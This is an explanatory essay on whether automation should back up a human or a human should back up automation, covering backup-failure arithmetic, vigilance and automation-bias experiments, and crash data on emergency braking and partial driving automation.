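# Automation backing up the human versus the human backing up automation

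## The two arrangements and how a backup reduces errors

People and automatic systems often share a task so that one does the work and the other, the backup, catches mistakes. In a human-primary arrangement, the person does the task, and automation steps in or gives a warning when it detects an error. For example, a spelling checker underlines words that look wrong as a person writes. In an automation-primary arrangement, automation does the task, and the person watches or reviews it to catch its errors, as when someone reads through a machine-translated letter before sending it.

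The same equipment can often be used in either arrangement. A camera and computer that recognise a stopped lorry can brake for a driver who has not noticed it, or they can drive the car while the driver watches. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long suspected that this choice matters for safety. The case for keeping the person primary is that a machine backup prevents accidents without making people less careful, and that people cannot keep up the kind of attention that watching a machine takes. Only evidence can settle these claims about behaviour, but simple arithmetic shows how far behaviour would have to shift to change which arrangement is safer.

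### From cockpits to cars

By 1980 microprocessors had made it feasible to automate much of what airline pilots did by hand. In *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA asked whether airlines should do so. They distinguished two kinds of automation. An autopilot automates control, so the pilot monitors the computer, whereas a warning system automates monitoring, so the computer monitors the pilot. A cockpit can have a lot or a little of either. Wiener and Curry saw high workload and fatigue as the dangers of fully manual control, and boredom, complacency and erosion of competence as the dangers of automatic control.

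Designers at the time tended to believe both that machines should take over moment-to-moment control while a human stood by for emergencies, and that humans are poor at standing by. Wiener and Curry did not dispute either belief, but they objected to the hope that automation could therefore eliminate human error, since it gave the human a new task in which to make errors. One of their examples was an Eastern Airlines flight near Miami in December 1972. The crew became absorbed in a landing-gear light that had failed to come on, and nobody noticed that the autopilot had disengaged. The aircraft descended in a slow spiral into the ground, although its instruments were working and an altitude chime was audible on the cockpit recording. Still, Wiener and Curry left open the question of when a monitoring pilot is worse at detecting failures than a pilot who is flying.

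In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who worked on industrial process control, observed that designers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the person cannot follow its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called monitoring such a system "an impossible task". Taking over is also hard, because manual skill fades without use and someone who has not been running a plant lacks an up-to-date picture of its state. Operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one. Yet operators usually have to take over when conditions are abnormal and they need more skill than average.

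Bainbridge also considered computers that counteract the operator's errors, from simple interlocks to more complex systems. Bainbridge advised that the computer check the effects of actions, and check the order of steps only where it matters, because a competent person may get a good result in a way the designer did not foresee.

Carmakers faced the same choice some decades later, and Toyota called its two options "Guardian" and "Chauffeur". In the speech transcribed in *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* (2019), the head of Toyota Research Institute described Guardian as a system that leaves the driver in control except when it anticipates a crash. It then alerts the driver and makes a correction. Pratt compared it to a fighter jet, where flight software translates the pilot's stick movements and keeps the aircraft within safe limits. Chauffeur replaces the driver, and Toyota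 described the aim as a car that ultimately needs no human oversight. A human supervises the car only in the earlier stages, when it can do most of the driving but not all of it.

The industry grades driving automation on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, set by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must keep watching, and at Level 5 it needs no driver anywhere. Ryan Eustice, who led Toyota's automated driving research, said in Mobility Engineering Tech's *As Early Autonomy Questions Roil the Industry, Toyota Hews to Driver-Enhancement Philosophy* that Guardian does not really map onto these levels, because they describe how far the system relieves the driver of the task. A Guardian car relieves the driver of none of it, however good its sensors and predictions are. The levels do not rank cars by safety. Eustice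 said the problem of vigilance arises at Levels 2 and 3, where the car drives but still needs a person to play some part.

### The arithmetic of a backup

In MIT Technology Review's *Toyota Tests Backseat-Driver Software That Could Take Control in Dangerous Moments*, Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, explained the appeal of Guardian with an example. If the driver and the system each have a 99% chance of detecting a hazard, together they have a 99.99% chance, which is much harder to achieve with a machine alone.

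If the primary errs with probability *p* and the backup misses such an error with probability *b*, the combined failure rate is *p* × *b*, because an accident requires both failures. In Shladover's example, this rate is 1% of 1%, or one hazard in 10,000.

Multiplying the two miss rates works only if the misses are independent, meaning that the system does no worse on the hazards the driver misses than on hazards in general. Low sun or heavy rain can hide the same pedestrian from both the driver and the camera. Suppose the driver and the system each miss 1% of all hazards, but the system misses 20% of those the driver misses. The pair then misses 0.2% of hazards, twenty times the 0.01% that multiplication gives. In the worst case, the system misses every hazard the driver misses, and the pair is no better than the driver alone.

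*Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* found this kind of overlap. People who searched the same pictures twice missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected if each miss were due to chance. The misses overlapped because some targets are hard to see. A person and a radar should share fewer blind spots than one person looking twice. Human checks also get worse at the same time as the work they back up. *Altitude Deviations* (Palmer, Hutchins and colleagues, 1993) found in reports by airline pilots that crews treat cross-checking as a luxury and drop it first when they are tired or busy.

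Toyota's plans raise the issue too. The company proposed that Guardian could also check a Chauffeur system "from another point of view", which is a sensible aim, but it was developing both from the same underlying technologies. Designers can also use dependence to their advantage by designing a backup to catch the errors people are known to make, such as looking away from the road. From here on, *b* means the share of the primary's actual errors that get past the backup, so the product is exact however much the errors of the two overlap.

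The formula also shows how much more careless people can become before a backup stops helping. Suppose people relax once they have a backup, and their error rate rises from *p* to *k* × *p*. The combined failure rate becomes *k* × *p* × *b*, which is still below the original *p* as long as *k* is less than 1/*b*. If a person errs 1% of the time and the backup misses half of those errors, the combined failure rate is 0.5%, and the person's error rate would have to double to cancel that gain. With a backup that misses one error in ten, it would have to rise tenfold. With a backup that misses nine in ten, a rise of about 11% is enough, so small changes in behaviour matter most when the backup is weak.

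The same calculation can favour the automation-primary arrangement. If automation errs 0.2% of the time and the person watching it misses 60% of its errors, the combined failure rate is 0.12%. Even with such a poor watcher, that is less than a quarter of the rate for the careful person with the mediocre backup.

| Arrangement | Primary errs | Backup misses | Failures in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
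| Person alone | 1% | – | 100 |
| Person, with automation as backup | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| Person grown twice as careless, same backup | 2% | 50% | 100 |
| Automation alone | 0.2% | – | 20 |
| Automation, with a person watching | 0.2% | 60% | 12 |

In this example almost all of the advantage comes from the automation, which even unwatched would have a lower error rate than the human-primary pair. With the same watcher, the automation-primary pair would have the lower error rate as long as the automation erred less than about 0.83% of the time. The difficulty of watching is therefore an argument against automation that is safe only if somebody watches it well, not against good automation.

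The table leaves out false alarms, when the backup reacts to an error that nobody has made. In 10,000 tasks, the person who errs 1% of the time makes 100 errors, of which the backup catches 50. If the backup also flags 1% of the 9,900 tasks done correctly, it produces 99 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its alerts are false. With a more careful person, who errs on 0.1% of tasks, about 95% of the same backup's alerts would be false. People who get mostly false alarms learn to ignore the alerts, as Wiener and Curry noted with the fable of the boy who cried wolf. *b* then rises, because the backup can't catch an error if its warning is ignored.

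A false alarm can also cause an accident. Wiener and Curry described a Texas International jet at Denver whose stall warning went off falsely during take-off. The crew had little choice but to believe it, so they aborted the take-off and ran off the end of the runway. A fuller formula is therefore *k* × *p* × *b* + *f*, where *f* stands for the failures the backup causes. Shladover similarly worried that mistaken interventions by Guardian would undermine drivers' trust and might lead to new kinds of accident. A backup can still be worthwhile despite false alarms. Pilots complained constantly about false alarms from the ground proximity warning system, but Wiener and Curry judged it very favourably because crashes into terrain had fallen dramatically since its introduction.

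### Why watching is hard

The table uses a fixed miss rate of 60% for the watcher. In practice, the rate depends on how long the person has been watching and how often there is anything to find.

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who studied radar watches in the 1940s, measured how detection changes over time. He sat people in front of a blank dial with a pointer that moved one step every second. Now and then it jumped two steps, and the observer had to press a key. Over a two-hour session, observers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter of them after that. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's work that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The clock figures alone don't support so strong a conclusion,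 since Mackworth's observers went on catching roughly three signals in four. But they had a signal to catch every few minutes, while someone who supervises a reliable machine may wait weeks for one.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they are not short of time. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* stresses that Mackworth's signals were gone in an instant, whereas a baggage screener or a radiologist can look at an image for as long as they like. Reviewing a machine's finished work is closer to the screener's situation. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested that situation in 2005 by asking people to look for a tool among other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. One likely reason is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner.

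Some of those laboratory misses were hasty keypresses, which people could correct when they were able to take back their last answer. Hasty keypresses do not explain the misses in a real clinic, though. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the regular workload of a hospital screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half of the images showed cancer, they missed 12%.

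People miss a larger share of still rarer targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a luggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

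As a rough illustration, the formula can be applied to those numbers. If automation errs 1% of the time and a watcher misses 8% of its errors, the pair fails 0.08% of the time. If the automation improves until it errs 0.15% of the time, but the watcher's miss rate rises to 73%, the pair fails 0.11% of the time. The pair has become slightly less reliable even though the automation is nearly seven times more reliable. These figures are not forecasts, since a luggage game is very different from a control room. But Wiener and Curry had suggested something similar, that an intermediate level of reliability might be the insidious one because it gives an undeserved impression of high reliability. Five years later, in *Cockpit Automation*, Wiener (1985) described cockpit equipment so dependable that the pilot's ability to monitor it effectively was questionable.

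Most attempts to remove the rarity effect have failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of a picture they have not looked at yet. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had more success by scattering 50 known targets among 250 ordinary searches and telling people afterwards where each one had been. People then found more of the real targets as well. Airport security already uses a similar method, projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of bags. The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones, which is a problem for anyone supervising automation, because its next error may not resemble any previous one. Bainbridge had warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, since the operator would stop trusting it. Planted errors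 may avoid this problem if the operator soon learns that they were only tests.

*Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) compared both arrangements in a desktop driving simulator. All participants did a distracting number task during the drive. Some supervised a car that drove itself, while others drove with automation that took over when eye tracking indicated that they were distracted. Each drive lasted under three minutes and included two obstacles that the automation could not detect. Supervisors did not respond to the obstacle in 16 of 52 encounters (31%). Drivers with a backup failed to notice the obstacle or did not try to respond in 3 of 102 encounters (3%).

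That is a large gap in attention, even allowing for the fact that an experimenter judged the drivers by eye while steering and brake records showed what the supervisors did. The backup kept drivers attentive, but they still hit the obstacle, a fallen tree, 45 times in those 102 encounters, while the twelve people who drove with no automation never hit it. In 19 of the collisions, the driver was trying to steer clear but could not get control back from the automation. Technical faults accounted for another 18. In the formula, *f* far outweighed the other terms.

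### When the backup becomes the primary

A human-primary arrangement can also become an automation-primary one without anyone deciding to change it. The standard example is the altitude alerter in airliners. Air traffic controllers separate aircraft by assigning them altitudes, usually at least 1,000 feet apart. When a crew accepts a new altitude, one pilot dials it into the alerter. The pilots are then supposed to follow the altimeter during the climb or descent and call out when they have 1,000 feet to go. The alerter is a backup in case they forget. On many aircraft it sounded a chime about 900 feet before the assigned altitude and gave a warning if the aircraft later strayed from it.

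Because the chime came on every climb and descent, pilots could wait for it instead of watching the altimeter. Wiener called this primary-secondary task inversion, meaning that the device that should back up the pilot's monitoring becomes the pilot's main source of information. In one report that Palmer and colleagues analysed, both pilots were programming the flight computer while descending to 15,000 feet. A horn sounded at about 14,600 feet. The captain took it for the routine reminder and announced that they were coming down through 16,000. The first officer looked up and saw that they were 500 feet too low.

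According to the formula, if inversion is complete and the person stops checking altogether, the pair misses every hazard that the alarm misses. Shladover's driver and system, each with a 99% chance of detecting a hazard, would together detect 99% of hazards instead of 99.99%. With an alarm that misses half of the hazards, the pair would do far worse than an attentive person with no alarm.

Some pilots objected to the chime on these grounds, and others said it went off so often that they no longer heard it. Regulators made it optional, and some newer airliners came without it. Crews of those aircraft then reported missing their altitudes and blamed the lack of a chime. One crew cleared to 3,000 feet sank to 2,200. They had trusted an autopilot that had never before failed to level off, and the aircraft's only reminder was a dim light. These reports cannot show whether removing the chime made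 flying safer or more dangerous, because pilots file them voluntarily and don't report the altitudes they held correctly.

Palmer and colleagues relayed a proposal for a compromise in which the alerter would sound only if the aircraft had to level off immediately to avoid overshooting. Pilots would hear it too rarely to get used to it and would have no routine chime to wait for, but they might still relax because they knew it was there. Cabrall and colleagues tried to prevent this by hiding the backup from half of the drivers who had one and letting them believe they were driving an ordinary car. Those drivers looked away from the road about as much as the ones who could see the backup's status on the dashboard (55% of the time against 53%), though a drive of under three minutes leaves little time to learn to rely on a backup.

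## Two laboratory flight tasks: watching an automatic system and being prompted by one

Pilots' reports show that a crew can start waiting for an altitude chime, but not how much attention they lose as a result. Two experiments from the 1990s measured this kind of loss in simulated flight. In one, people watched an automatic system that monitored for them, while in the other they did the monitoring themselves and a computer prompted them.

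### Watching a system that misses malfunctions

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. An automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and the person had to catch the ones it missed while steering by hand and managing the fuel. The monitoring was therefore automation-primary.

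The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some people it stayed constant, either low or high, and for others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes with automation, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues called this the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance.

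When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people monitor poorly because they are bored, since monitoring alone is surely duller than monitoring while flying. Each session lasted only half an hour, so a vigilance decrement might still have appeared on a longer watch. Within that half-hour, though, monitoring suffered because other tasks competed with it. Someone who must keep steering and managing fuel has a good reason to look less often at the task that automation seems to be handling.

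The rarity of failures is not a full explanation either. A routine with constantly low reliability misses more malfunctions than one that is reliable half of the time, so people who worked with it had more to find. But its performance never changed, whereas people have a reason to look again when a routine gets noticeably worse every 20 minutes. Bainbridge objected to making a computer fail on purpose so that its operator stays alert, and the same objection would apply to deliberately varying a real system's reliability. Handing control back to the operator from time to time is a more practical way to prevent complacency, and *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* gives it as an example of a known remedy.

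A later experiment, *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), supports the point about workload. Its 96 participants supervised automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, and they detected fewer failures when their workload was high. Reliability made little difference. Eye tracking showed that participants divided their attention about equally among the displays, although the least reliable one needed the most checking. They also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, which at least give a person something to check.

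### Being prompted by an aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the person did the monitoring. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the experiment, eighty undergraduates each kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges for readings in the red zone, and pressed a button when they passed marked points on a map. They each flew eight flights of about eight minutes, with 100 events in total that required a response.

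Half of the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid might miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Students could therefore guard against the aid's errors by checking the gauges and map.

The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. It gave no prompt on six of them, and students with the aid missed 41% of these six events, compared with 3% for students without it, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Researchers call this an omission error, meaning that a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. Both groups faced the same events and the same scoring, which counted any button press as noticing the event, even if it was the wrong button.

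On the other six events, the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed 65% of these recommendations. Following a wrong recommendation is a commission error, and omission and commission errors together make up automation bias. Only one student resisted all six recommendations, while 23% of students followed all of them. The unaided group received no recommendations, so it has no comparable figure.

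Skitka's report shows that students with the aid did better over the whole experiment. The abstract of the published paper says that people without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true of the events on which the aid failed. The middle row of this table is the last row minus the first.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
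| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid were more than 13 times as likely as students without it to miss an event that came without a prompt, a far larger change in behaviour than the doubling that would cancel the benefit of a mediocre backup. The aid still helped overall because it was right so often. If the students had behaved the same way, an aid that failed on about a fifth of events, instead of 12%, would have had no net benefit.

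Even so, the students gained much less from the aid than they could have. The aid was right on 88 events, so a student who simply followed it every time would have scored 88. The aided students, who also had accurate gauges, averaged 88.67. Unaided students had handled nearly all of the 12 events on which the aid failed, so an aided student who paid as much attention as they did could have scored close to 100. The aided students also steered no better than the others, so the effort they saved on monitoring did not go into flying.

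On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it gave correct instructions 82% of the time when it actually did so 94% of the time. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take shortcuts, and compared sharing a task with a computer to working in a group, where people tend to make less effort than they do alone. Alberdi et al. (2009) objected to calling such errors "over-reliance" because the term encourages employers to respond with training or new procedures, although the errors have several causes and training does not address all of them. Trust has also been an inconsistent predictor in later research. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, published in 2025, did not replicate an earlier finding that people who trusted automation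 more were slower to take over when it failed.

This experiment counts against the claim that people stay as careful when a machine backs them up. The students were responsible for the monitoring and the aid was there to help them, but this did not keep them attentive. Because the aid announced almost every event, they could wait for the announcement. Wiener saw the same primary-secondary task inversion with the altitude alerter.

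### Alerts that come after the person has acted

Skitka's aid was unusual for a backup because it prompted students before they had missed anything. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested software that checked each prescription only after the user had entered it, and showed an alert if it detected a problem. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe drugs for nine hypothetical patients. Each patient's list included one drug that would be unsafe for that patient. Students could look up any drug in a reference work and were told to double-check the alerts against it.

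Students missed the unsafe drug in 49% of cases without alerts and in 8% with correct alerts. In a third condition, the software missed the unsafe drug and flagged a safe one instead, and students missed the unsafe drug in 78% of cases. They also left out the safe drug in 64% of those cases, compared with 7% without alerts. So people can become less careful even when the backup acts only after they do.

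The false alert may have made the omissions worse. A student who has just removed one drug from a list may think the problem is solved and stop looking. The experiment cannot separate this effect from general reliance on the software, because the faulty version always made both mistakes together.

These results also suggest how bad a backup would have to be before people were better off without it. If we ignore false alarms and assume that students behaved the same way whatever the software's record, the software would have to miss about 59% of the unsafe prescriptions. The backup helps mostly because unaided students missed half of the errors, so they had much less vigilance to lose than Skitka's students, who had noticed nearly everything.

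Lyell and colleagues also questioned how far Parasuraman's finding about competing tasks applies. The medical students showed automation bias even though prescribing was their only task, whereas many researchers had believed that the bias arises only when people have several things to do at once. Neither interruptions nor longer, more complicated cases made a significant difference. One possible reason is that checking a drug alert takes more effort than glancing at a gauge, because it means opening a reference work and comparing it with the patient's history.

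### Accountability and training as remedies

If people check less because they feel the machine has taken over some of the responsibility, giving that responsibility back to them might help. *Check the box!*, a 2023 study of AI in hiring, cites flight simulations in which people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

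The result with airline pilots was less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots of highly automated aircraft through simulated flights and found that making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case an employer could not produce the same behaviour by telling pilots they are accountable. Professional pilots also answer for their flying every day, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little.

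Skitka tried several other remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some students learned that they could verify the aid's recommendations and others that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared next to every recommendation. Neither a second crew member nor the word on the screen made a significant difference. Training affected commission errors, and *Check the box!* reports that students who had learned about automation bias did better than the control group. But none of the remedies reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Unlike a wrong recommendation, a missing prompt gives people no occasion to remember their training.

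Training could also let people experience the automation's failures, instead of only telling them that it can fail. The 1993 experiment offers some support, since people whose system regularly became unreliable kept checking it. However, their system kept failing during the test itself, so the result does not show that failures in training would keep someone alert months later with a system that works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Skitka's results with trained students suggest that training can still reduce one part of that bias.

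Showing people more about how an aid works has not helped much either. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 experiment with an aid that recommended manoeuvres, people followed 61% of its wrong recommendations when the aid was transparent and 51% when it was not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Across both versions, they accepted 75% of its correct recommendations and 57% of its wrong ones, so they did not follow it blindly but were still poor at telling good advice from bad.

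### Students and professionals

Skitka's volunteers were students earning course credit, and no lives were at risk if they missed a gauge, so professionals might behave differently. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this objection. Of the studies it collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Most of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing something unrelated to their jobs. All four that found no bias had experts do a task that fitted their work, and the few among the nine that also did this found much weaker evidence of bias than the rest. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly.

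A similar dispute concerns the "lumberjack" effect, the idea that more automation improves routine performance but makes things worse when the automation fails, as a taller tree falls harder. The main meta-analysis supporting it covered 18 studies, but none of real operators in complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, questioned whether the existing data are a suitable basis for design decisions in such settings. Their 2020 paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reports that they did not find the effect among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had not properly tested the prediction. Because of this disagreement, the laboratory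 results are weaker evidence about complex workplaces than their number would suggest.

Low motivation cannot fully explain Skitka's result, though. The students without the aid had just as little at stake, but they missed only 3% of the critical events. Boredom or indifference alone would have made both groups careless. At most, unmotivated students did less because the aid gave them the opportunity.

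Professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today described tests in which airline pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator, and a warning display falsely reported an engine fire. Although the experimenters had reminded the pilots that they had five other indicators of a fire, nearly all of them shut down the engine. Afterwards, they said on a questionnaire that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to remember seeing confirming signs that had not been there, so asking people whether they checked is unreliable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that experience reduces the effect of wrong AI advice on radiologists but does not remove it.

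*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and judged better when to trust the algorithm. Kahn and colleagues think military training and experience with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also students, and their reward was a small amount of course credit, so high stakes in the experiment cannot explain their greater care.

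The timing of the advice may matter too. Kahn's participants had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice, while Skitka's students received instructions from the aid as each event occurred. According to the 2025 survey, people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation before forming their own view, and can decide more accurately when they form a view first and then use the AI to check it.

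Researchers are still unsure which conditions matter most. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software made an incorrect judgement 26% more likely, but it describes the evidence on the causes, including time pressure, as inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the size and persistence of automation bias vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Laboratory aids also fail much more often than most equipment that people use at work. Skitka's students met a dozen failures in little over an hour, while a pilot or driver may go months without one and so have far less reason to keep checking.

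## Automatic emergency braking and lane centring in the same cars

Cars provide evidence that researchers cannot get from short laboratory sessions, because people drive them for years and many cars have both arrangements. In town, the driver is in control, and the car brakes if the driver doesn't notice that the traffic ahead has stopped. On a motorway, the same person can press a button to let the car steer and control its speed, but then has to watch for its mistakes.

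### What each system does

Automatic emergency braking monitors the road ahead with cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light). *Advanced driver assistance*, Mueller's overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes the usual sequence. When the car gets too close to the vehicle in front, the system warns the driver and prepares the brakes. If the driver does not respond, the system brakes, and the driver must resume full control immediately afterwards. The driver remains responsible for steering, choosing a speed and watching for hazards throughout, and on most trips the system neither warns nor brakes.

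Braking too late to avoid a crash can still reduce the damage. IIHS, a research body funded by US car insurers, ran a Mercedes into the back of a stationary Chevrolet at 25 mph and did about $28,000 of damage. Emergency braking had cut the car's speed by 13 mph in track tests, so IIHS repeated the crash at 12 mph, which did $5,700 of damage.

Lane departure prevention is a similar backup for steering. If the car starts to drift across a lane marking and the driver has not signalled, the system steers or brakes lightly to bring it back.

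Partial automation combines two systems that work continuously. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver has chosen and slows down to keep a set distance from the vehicle in front. Lane centring keeps the car in the middle of its lane, including on curves. The driver has to watch the road, recognise a situation that the automation cannot handle, and take over in time. The car may give no warning, because it cannot warn of an obstacle it has failed to detect. The driver is then in the same position as Skitka's students when their aid gave no prompt.

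Emergency braking normally stays on while partial automation is driving, so the automation has two backups, the driver and the emergency brakes. But Cicchino (2024) points out in *Convenience or safety system?* that partial automation uses similar sensors to crash avoidance systems and has the same limitations. If cruise control does not slow down for a stationary lorry because the radar has not recognised it, the emergency brakes may not react either, which would leave the driver as the only backup.

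People also use the two systems differently. Mueller reports that emergency braking was switched on in 93% of more than 2,000 vehicles researchers checked at dealerships in 2023. Drivers have to turn on partial automation each time they want it, and most do so only occasionally.

### Effects on crashes

*Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government, linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states. Cars with emergency braking ran into the vehicle in front 49.1% less often than cars without it. The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries but 41.8% for fatal or serious crashes, perhaps because these more often involve extreme speeds or impaired drivers. The systems have also improved, with the reduction rising from 45.5%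 in model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% in 2021–2023.

The researchers did not know how far each car had travelled, so they used crashes in which the car was hit from behind to account for differences in time spent in traffic. A car's own emergency braking should have no effect on those crashes. If cars without the system hit the vehicle in front 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with it do so 51 times for every 100, the reduction is 49%. The analysis also adjusted for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and other conditions.

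This method would exaggerate the benefit if emergency braking often stopped cars for no reason and caused them to be hit from behind. That does not seem to be a large problem. *PARTS*, a page by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes a newer analysis that used each vehicle's mileage and found a 50% reduction, compared with 48% by the usual method.

In the formula from the first section, a 49% reduction means that *k* × *b* is about 0.51, if we ignore crashes caused by the braking itself. If drivers are as careful as before, the system prevents about half of the crashes they would otherwise have caused. If they have become less careful, it must be preventing more than half. We cannot tell from the crash figures which is true, but the 49% reduction already includes the effect of any such change in behaviour.

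By contrast, IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, based mainly on BMW and Nissan cars that had been on the road for several years. In an earlier comparison by its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), insurance claims for damage to other people's vehicles were 8% lower for Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and emergency braking than for Rogues without them. Adding cruise control or partial automation brought no further reduction. For BMWs, the reduction was 13% with warning and emergency braking and 25% when the car also had adaptive cruise control, but partial automation brought no significant further reduction.

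Claims data do not record the type of road, so minor crashes in town could hide a benefit on motorways. Cicchino therefore looked only at rear-end and lane departure crashes that police recorded on motorways and similar roads in 17 states. The Nissan results at first seemed to favour partial automation. Compared with Rogues that had no crash avoidance features, rear-end crash rates were 49% lower for those with warning and emergency braking, 54% lower for those that also had adaptive cruise control, and 62% lower for those with ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation.

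Cicchino then looked at crashes on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely use ProPILOT and where its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. The apparent benefit was just as large there, so something else about those cars or their owners was probably responsible. Headlights are one possible explanation, because Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have good ones and the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark.

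BMWs with adaptive cruise control or partial automation also had a more capable emergency braking system, so Cicchino could not tell which feature had prevented rear-end crashes. The better braking may also explain the larger fall in insurance claims that HLDI found. Partial automation made no significant difference to lane departure crashes, where the braking system did not complicate the comparison.

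None of these studies recorded whether partial automation was on at the time of a crash. If drivers used it for a fifth of their motorway miles and it prevented a quarter of the crashes that would otherwise have happened on those miles, the motorway crash rate would fall by only 5%, which a study of two manufacturers' cars could easily miss. A small increase would be just as hard to detect, so the comparison does not show that partial automation is dangerous either. The cars date from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may perform better.

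The cars with partial automation also had crash avoidance features, so the comparison tests whether letting the car drive adds anything once the car already backs up the driver. It does not compare the two arrangements directly. PARTS offers a rough check across more brands. Lane departure warning and prevention together reduced single-vehicle road-departure crashes by 5.3%, and the same package with lane centring reduced them by 4.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. Only the package with lane centring showed a statistically significant reduction in fatal or serious crashes. The estimate was 12%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 1% to 21%.

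Partial automation also has less potential to prevent deaths and injuries, because it is meant mainly for roads that are already relatively safe. Mueller cites an estimate that if cars drove every mile on US interstates without crashing, road deaths would fall by at most 17% and injuries by 9%.

Automation that doesn't need a human to watch it has done much better. Mueller reports that Waymo's driverless taxis were involved in 68% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers in the same cities, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. This supports the point that making automation primary can be very safe if the automation is good enough on its own. The gap does not measure the effect of removing the human watcher, though, because the taxis also have their own sensors and operate only in certain areas.

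### Attention under partial automation

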